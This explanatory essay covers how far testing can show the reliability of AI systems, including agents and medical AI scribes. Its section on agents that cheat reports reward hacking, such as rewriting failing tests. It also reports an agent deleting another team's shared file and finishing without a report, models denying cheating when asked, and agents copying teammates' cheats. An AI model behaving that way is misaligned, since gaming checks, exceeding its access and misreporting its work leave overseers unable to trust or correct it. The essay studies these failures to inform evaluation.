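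They then looked at two ways around this. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. This works if the versions fail independently, but when other researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers also could not establish independence at very low failure rates, because joint failures would take centuries to appear.

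Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. An AI that drafts documents is such a system, since it can produce 300,000 practice sheets in little time. But somebody has to check whether each sheet is right. The hospital pays $20 per check, so checking 3,000 sheets costs $60,000 and checking 300,000 costs $6 million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no idea of the rate and sees a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

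*t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To give the same odds for a billion hours, an observer must first see it run for a billion hours without failing.

Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, leaving many that rarely cause one. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault.

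### What else can carry the weight

Both arguments concern what testing can show by itself. One reply is that testers always know something beforehand, which can reduce the testing needed. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% sure that serious errors are rarer than one in 1,000, and other hospitals' records already justify being 80% sure that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. It assumes the worst case consistent with this belief: the rate is exactly one in 10,000 if the belief is right, and just over one in 1,000 if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its confidence then rises from 80% to 95% after about 1,730 sheets without a serious error, instead of 3,000.

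This is a simple case of *conservative Bayesian inference*, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends to self-driving cars. The hospital can do less testing only if it already has reason to believe that the error rate is well below the limit. If it is 80% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, but not how far below, then in the worst case the rate is either just below or just above the limit, and error-free results can't show which.

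The belief also needs a basis, such as a supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give only 90%, and that assumes the new product is like the old ones.

A second check on the AI's output can reduce the testing needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing the machine-learning system with a separate safety system simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The hospital could have a simple program block any dose above a listed maximum. If the AI writes an overdose on at most one sheet in 1,000 and the program misses at most one overdose in 100, at most one sheet in 100,000 has an overdose that gets past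 both. Showing this takes about 3,000 sheets without an overdose and 300 blocked overdoses, rather than 300,000 sheets. However, this calculation assumes that the AI and the program fail independently. A new drug may be missing from the list and also be one the AI is more likely to get wrong, so the program may fail on the sheets where the hospital most needs it.

The other option is to release the system gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method that bases each stage of a release on how much trouble-free operation can be expected from the evidence so far. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after 3,000 sheets without a serious error, there is a 9% chance of at least one in the next 300. If the hospital can accept that risk, it releases the next 300 on one ward, checks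 them closely, and uses the results to decide on the next stage. But patients in the early stages bear the risk while the hospital collects evidence.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted looser requirements early in a system's life as one option, provided that people treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. They also said that readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence. But they thought their basic message still held.

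### Driving as a test case

Self-driving cars are a good example of this problem because people have counted both the miles and the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that their death rate per mile is no higher than that of human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

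That is the minimum, since it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving the cars before releasing them to the public. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

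By September 2026, Waymo, Google's successor in this business, had reported 271 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, according to the company's figures in Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure for the reduction as 82%. These figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. With 185 crashes, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by about 14% either way, far too little to explain an 82% reduction.

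The remaining doubt about injuries is therefore whether the comparison is fair, such as whether the human figures come from similar streets and count the same kinds of crash. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) helps address this doubt. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) identified Austin as an exception. The study's rate implies only about 64 Waymo crashes in total, so the figure for any single city must be based on few crashes.

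Waymo's 271 million miles support the claim that its cars injure fewer people where they operate, and are good evidence about crashes in general. The mileage cannot yet show, without other evidence, that the cars kill fewer people. At the 2013 death rate, it is just short of what Kalra and Paddock required, even with no deaths. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement falls to 250 million miles, so 271 million without a death would be just enough. A single death in a crash involving one of the cars, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 395 million. The national rate is also easier to beat on city streets, which have fewer deaths per mile than rural roads.

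In the December 2025 mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin did not consider the RAND calculation outdated. The arithmetic has not changed, but a company has since driven about as many miles as the calculation's minimum. It drove those miles carrying passengers, so the evidence came only after the vehicles' release.

### Why the rule of three is optimistic

The rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the real ones. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients have failing kidneys, but only 1% of the test sheets are for such patients. A clean trial of 3,000 sheets then includes only 30 kidney patients, so the rule supports only an error rate below 10% for them. Even a representative trial of that size would include only 150, enough for a limit of 2%. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point that a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used,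 so one hospital's clean trial may not apply to the next.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers write 300 cases and reword each one ten times, they have 3,000 sheets, but an AI that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too. In the extreme case, where the AI gets either all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, the 3,000 sheets provide only as much evidence as 300, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) builds this possibility into conservative Bayesian inference, so that assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

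A third assumption is that graders notice every error. If they find only half of the serious ones, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that this made it more important to ask whether the test equipment and whatever judges the answers could be trusted.

Finally, the count applies only to the system the hospital tested. Strictly, each update resets the count to zero, since a new version may fail where the old one did not. At 100 sheets a day, collecting 30,000 sheets takes 300 days, so if the supplier replaces the model every few months, the hospital never reaches that total.

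Throwing away all the earlier evidence seems too severe, so researchers have tried to work out how much of it assessors can keep. The methods need an assumption about the change, for example that the new version is probably no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer difficult situations. The assessor starts with 80% confidence. In the new setting, 200 clean scenarios raise this to 84%. A further 1,000 from the old setting raise it to only about 90%, and more evidence from the old setting adds almost nothing after that.

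### Errors over a long task

Each trial so far has been one short task. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, so small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the task, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To complete them 99% of the time, it must get 99.99% of steps right. Checking each step as the agent works helps a lot. If the checks find and correct 80% of the errors, the agent with 99% accuracy completes the task 82% of the time.

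Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks it has timed people doing. METR reports the task length, measured by how long people take, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however far it has got. Its success rate would then halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is the half-life, and it is the figure METR reports.

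On this model, the longest task an agent can do with success rate *q* is ln(*q*)/ln(0.5) times its half-life. That is about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 52 seconds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data at the time, METR had measured task lengths of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes at 80%. Ord called the results only suggestive and did not know whether they would hold for other kinds of task.

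In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. A new analysis had fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ). The constant *s* sets the timescale, and the hazard rate falls over time if *k* is below 1. The analysis estimated that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

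This makes the outlook for high reliability worse. If *k* is 0.6, the agent with a one-hour half-life is 99% reliable only for tasks of about three seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% limit about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that these limits are "deeply uncertain", which matters because much useful work requires at least 99% reliability.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the data cannot establish a falling hazard rate either. If some tasks are hard and others easy, an agent with a constant hazard rate on each task fails most of the hard ones early. Its overall success rate then drops quickly and levels off, just as it would if the hazard rate fell within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that even rising hazard rates can produce the same curve.

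Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The task was a chain of simple sums, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. A second model showed a larger drop on a longer version. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second.

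These were small models on an artificial task, but the result is a reason not to estimate errors on long tasks by measuring errors on single steps and multiplying, which would have been too optimistic here. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value from step 24 and posed the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly the short-task level. Checking the work halfway may therefore reduce later errors as well as catch earlier ones, but only if the person checking passes on the correct value.

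### Forecasting errors that nobody has seen

The rule of three counts every clean trial equally, although some may have come closer to failure than others. A language model's output can vary even when the prompt is the same, so one prompt might produce a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries and another once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

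They estimate, for each test prompt, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. Using only the highest probabilities, they then estimate how the maximum grows as the number of prompts increases. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that the highest probabilities fall on a straight line after a suitable rescaling. They extend this line to forecast the maximum for a larger number of prompts.

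For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a dangerous answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen from six to four, a factor of 1.5. If the trend is a straight line on Jones and colleagues' scale, each further tenfold increase in prompts divides that number by 1.5 again. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then produce a dangerous answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

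Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts could predict several kinds of behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method is a large improvement on the rule of three but needs stronger assumptions. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the real ones, and the line must stay straight beyond the data. These assumptions may fail if users start looking for prompts that break the AI, or if it gets one drug's dose wrong every time and no test prompt mentions that drug.

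The method also needs the probability that each test prompt will produce the behaviour, which takes many samples to estimate when the behaviour is rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by steering the model towards harmful answers, so that they appear often enough to count, and then correcting for the steering. If an answer is 1,000 times more likely from the steered model than from the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates cover only the tested prompts, so the hospital would still have to know what its real prompts will look like.

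## What tests show about the dependability of AI systems

Most published tests of AI systems give the system each task once and report the share it got right. Such a test would give the hospital an estimate of the error rate, but it would not show whether the AI gets the same sheet right every time, or whether its stated confidence could help a pharmacist find the sheets with errors. Some recent tests measure these things, and a few also measure how harmful the errors are and whether the AI conceals them.

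Two AI agents that handle refund requests for an airline could each get 90% of requests right but fail in different ways. Agent A could handle nine kinds of request correctly every time and always fail on a tenth, equally common kind, while Agent B could have a 10% chance of failing on any request. The agents would score differently on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and on *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed.

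| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which always fails on the same tenth of requests | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B, which fails on a random tenth | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

A programmer who can run five attempts and keep the one that works cares about pass@5, but an airline cares more about pass^5, because each customer gets one attempt and expects the same treatment as everyone else.

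Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the American standards agency, points out that Agent A is easier to manage once the airline knows its weakness, since staff can take over the requests it always gets wrong. But A's weakness may be harder to discover. With B, the airline could run every request twice and have a person check the 18% of cases in which one attempt is right and the other wrong, leaving only the 1% that are wrong both times. Comparing two attempts by A would not reveal any errors, because they always agree.

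### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They divided reliability into four dimensions, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Consistency* is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task, and *robustness* is whether it copes when conditions change. *Predictability* is whether its confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. *Safety* covers only how often it breaks the rules of its task and how much harm that does.

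The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

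The researchers ran every task five times with identical wording. They also reworded each task in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations typical of real users. In other tests, they caused faults such as timeouts in a fifth of the agents' tool calls and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

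Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

Consistency was one of the weak points. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task, which is 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Scores were low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents may be even less consistent in normal use.

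In robustness tests, most agents coped well with timeouts and changed data formats. Rewording the request, for example by using "pls", caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models did much worse. On an open-ended task, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to start a different search, and it may never recover.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, although nearly all agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Models improved less at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An AI that gets 98% of medication sheets right and states 98% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which sheets to check. On GAIA, this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones did not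 improve noticeably, and some of the newest models were worse at it. On τ-bench it generally improved, but for most models, setting aside the least confident answers still worked no better than setting aside answers at random. These results weaken the case for having pharmacists read only the drafts the AI is least confident about.

A test of consumer products also found confident errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 problems in Indian contract law in early 2026. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with confidence of at least 9 out of 10 on 6.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15% and Meta AI on 31.7%. On ten cases involving recent law, mainly a 2018 change to the rules on enforcing contracts, accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%. The prompt told each system to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive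 verdict, which may have made all three sound surer than usual.

In the Princeton study, rule-following showed the clearest improvement. The newest models broke far fewer of τ-bench's rules than older ones did, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score so that averaging would not hide rare catastrophes.

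### How much weight the study can bear

Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents on two sets of tasks, using only one design of agent software around the models for each set, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI agents in general. The 26 airline tasks are also too few to reveal much about rare failures. By the rule of three, an agent that succeeded on all 26 might still fail on about 11% of such tasks.

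The measurements are also imperfect. The AI judge can misread a record, and the choice of measures is partly subjective. Rabanser and colleagues corrected their consistency calculation after readers of an earlier version found a mistake in it. Errors in the answer key can also make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. When the researchers dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability and safety scores improved for almost every agent.

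One objection to this approach is that agents will become reliable anyway as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also consistent and has no failures to predict. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents doing high-stakes work unsupervised would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of their failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track for this. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

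The hospital's figures give a similar threshold. If each error costs $50,000, checking stops being worthwhile above 99.95% accuracy. Above that level, it matters little which sheets the AI gets wrong, unless the errors are unusually harmful or happen all at once. So the objection seems right in principle, and the disagreement is about how soon AI systems will be that accurate.

### From half the time to nearly always

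A headline figure for AI performance can be of little use to someone who needs near-certainty, because progress at one success rate need not carry over to a stricter one. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people 4 hours and 49 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take them 27 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, the estimates were 59 and 15 minutes. The task length at 50% success had grown almost fivefold, while the length at 80% had less than doubled. Models have improved since, so these figures are not today's limits.

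A user who needs 99% success cannot tell from METR's 50% or 80% time horizon how long a task an agent can handle. If Claude Opus 4.5's chance of failing were the same in every minute, its half-life of 4 hours and 49 minutes would mean 99% success on tasks of up to about four minutes. METR fits a different curve, and extending that curve through the model's 50% and 80% points puts the limit for 99% success at about seven seconds. The same method gives 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older and weaker model.

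The newer model is unlikely to be less dependable on short tasks. More likely, the curve fits reasonably well in the middle of the range and badly at the far end, because a few odd or faulty tasks can determine whether a model appears to succeed 97% or 99% of the time. To learn which kinds of task an agent completes 99% of the time, testers have to give it hundreds of tasks of each kind and count the failures.

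### One set of notes, several error rates

Failures are harder to count when the output is a document. An *AI scribe* listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes, most of them from August 2026. The consultations involved no real patients. They included recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, American encounters from a research collection, and 40 scenarios that the team wrote.

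Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors twelve times and proposed 13,678, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then both checked each of these suspected errors against the transcript. They were told to reject any that had a defensible explanation, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 verified failures in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes.

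Some of the errors were alarming. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe wrote "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

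The scribes had no patient record to draw on in the test, so some failures might be less common in ordinary use. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

The second half of the study matters more to anyone who wants to use such a figure. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 suspected errors, and compared what would have counted as an error under different reviewers and instructions. In the strict reviews, the models had to reject any suspected error if they could defend doing so. In the new, looser review, Claude Opus 5 had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

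| Review | Suspected errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, strict, with a third model settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, looser | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes, transcripts and suspected errors were the same in every row. Changing only the instruction raised the share of notes judged faulty from 28% to 97%, and changing the model while keeping the strict instruction roughly doubled the 28%. The looser review kept every error that the strict panel had accepted and added 889 more. So the two reviews differed in how serious or certain a fault had to be to count. For example, the strict panel accepted 4% of the suspected errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the looser review accepted 89%.

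The standard even affected which product looked worse. One scribe did best under both instructions, but the other two changed places.

Human reviewers didn't settle which standard is right. A doctor on the team, who did not know which errors the panel had accepted, judged 20 of 21 accepted errors to be genuine. An independent clinician upheld all 12 accepted errors they reviewed. But the two also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, so they agreed with 45 of the 46 items in total. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that the errors were real or that the reviewers tended to accept whatever had been flagged. The result does suggest that clinicians would count more errors than the strict panel did.

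Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company, which benefits if buyers worry about how others count errors. The team released its findings and prompts so that others can repeat the count. The study's larger weakness is that it had no doctors' notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own study, which found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. A buyer who knew only the first number might reject the product without realising that doctors' notes also have a high error rate by that standard.

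The definition of error matters just as much in the hospital's cost calculation. Suppose that 2% of medication sheets have an error that costs $50,000, and another 50% have a clumsy phrase that costs $1. Counting only the serious errors gives an error rate of 2% and an average loss of $50,000 per error, or $1,000 a sheet. Counting everything gives an error rate of 52% and an average loss of about $1,924, which is still about $1,000 a sheet. Either definition works as long as the hospital uses it for both numbers. If it takes the 52% from one report and the $50,000 from another, it gets $26,000 a sheet and probably rejects a useful system. Underestimating the loss is more dangerous, and it can happen if the error rate comes from a reviewer who dismissed everything arguable, including some errors that could hurt a patient.

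### Grading the harm

Few tests grade errors by the harm they could do. Fox and colleagues graded theirs this way and rated 476 of 617 verified failures as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. The earlier stages had already removed many minor errors, so this result doesn't show that most scribe errors are critical. Some findings also describe the same mistake, and by one estimate the 618 findings amount to about 265 distinct errors.

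The grades are uncertain. When the team's doctor regraded 20 of the failures, 16 grades matched and the other four were more severe, while the independent clinician's grades tended to be less severe. The review panel rated two of 44 invented dates as important, but 12 were rated critical in the clinical grading. A wrong date may be harmless in a note about a sore throat but serious in one about a stroke, because stroke treatment depends on when the symptoms began. A hospital would therefore need graders who know what the document is for.

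Reports from users give a rough idea of harm outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents. An AI model graded about 79% of the incidents as doing little or no lasting damage, 17.1% as hard to put right, and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. The incidents are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without complaint, so the collection can't be used to calculate an error rate. It also leaves out any harm that users didn't notice.

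### Agents that cheat

Some failures go unnoticed because the agent has made the work look finished. AI developers call it *reward hacking* when an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the task properly. A programming agent might rewrite the tests its code is failing.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

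OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, averaging 0.8% across 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. A low average can hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%.

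Even a low rate of cheating matters, because checks that catch honest mistakes may miss it. Suppose an agent makes honest errors on 2% of tasks and the checks catch 80% of them, which leaves 0.4%. If the agent also cheats on 0.8% of tasks and the checks miss all of it, the total left undetected is 1.2% of tasks, two-thirds of it cheating. The rate in everyday work could well be lower than the rate Gray Swan found, since scenarios meant to measure cheating probably offer more opportunities for it than an average task does, but Gray Swan's graders may also have missed some cheating.

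Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skill by having them find a hidden piece of text without going outside set limits. When asked about attempted cheating, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing these rates with Gray Swan's 0.8% does not show that OpenAI's models have become more honest, because the tasks and the definition of cheating were different.

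Tests of agents working alone may also understate how often agents cheat in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too when it had been accepted, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A hospital that runs several agents on shared records should therefore test them together, and should probably keep rejected work where the other agents can't read it.

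Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a concern that cheating on an ordinary task might also predict worse behaviour elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### What newer models change

Gray Swan's results suggest that the choice of model now matters a great deal, and that a recent release date doesn't guarantee a low rate of cheating. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released around the same time as Neon, cheated in 18.6%. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

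There is less evidence on consistency. The newest model in the Princeton study came out in May 2026, so the study can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would give the same answer five times in a row. Consistency had improved little over two years of rising accuracy, which is a reason not to assume that they would. The scribe results are also hard to apply to current products, because no version number was disclosed for any of the three products tested. A hospital that buys one of them today can't tell whether it is getting the software that Fox and colleagues tested.

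The hospital could measure the AI's consistency itself at little cost. It could have the AI draft 300 medication sheets five times each and use a simple program to list every sheet on which the drugs or doses differ between drafts. To find the errors that the AI makes every time, a pharmacist would still have to check one draft of each sheet, which would cost $6,000 at $20 a check.

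## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

The cost calculation for the medication sheets assumed that a pharmacist catches 80% of the AI's errors. The hospital can't confirm that from its ordinary records, because nobody knows how many errors the AI made. Researchers can measure the catch rate by planting errors themselves. In two such experiments with mammograms, trained readers caught fewer than half of the planted errors.

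### Radiologists with a mistaken assistant

In the better known of the two, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

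| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively a catch rate. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, fell just short of the 46% the hospital needs to break even. Reading mammograms is a different task from checking doses, so the figures don't carry over, but they are a good reason not to take 80% for granted.

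Experience may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way, though each group made only 30 readings of these scans.

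The radiologists in the mammogram experiment never read without suggestions, so the gap of up to 60 points is larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions. They would probably have misread some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions anyway, and the correct suggestions probably helped them with the other 28.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. Readers using the AI also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

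Both experiments included far more AI errors than a radiologist would see in practice. Sánchez therefore treats them as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, not as estimates of how much harm such advice does in routine screening.

### Is the problem AI, or wrong advice?

Doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can also be misled. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

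Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't lower scores on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group and untrained physicians might have scored even lower.

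Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information harms reasoning, whatever its source. If so, the trial shows that bad advice misleads doctors, but not that it misleads them more when it comes from an AI. The trial can't test this because both groups knew their recommendations came from an AI.

A third group could settle it by receiving the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under the name of an experienced colleague. If they did just as badly, the reply would be right. A fourth group with no recommendations would instead show whether physicians do worse with wrong advice than with none.

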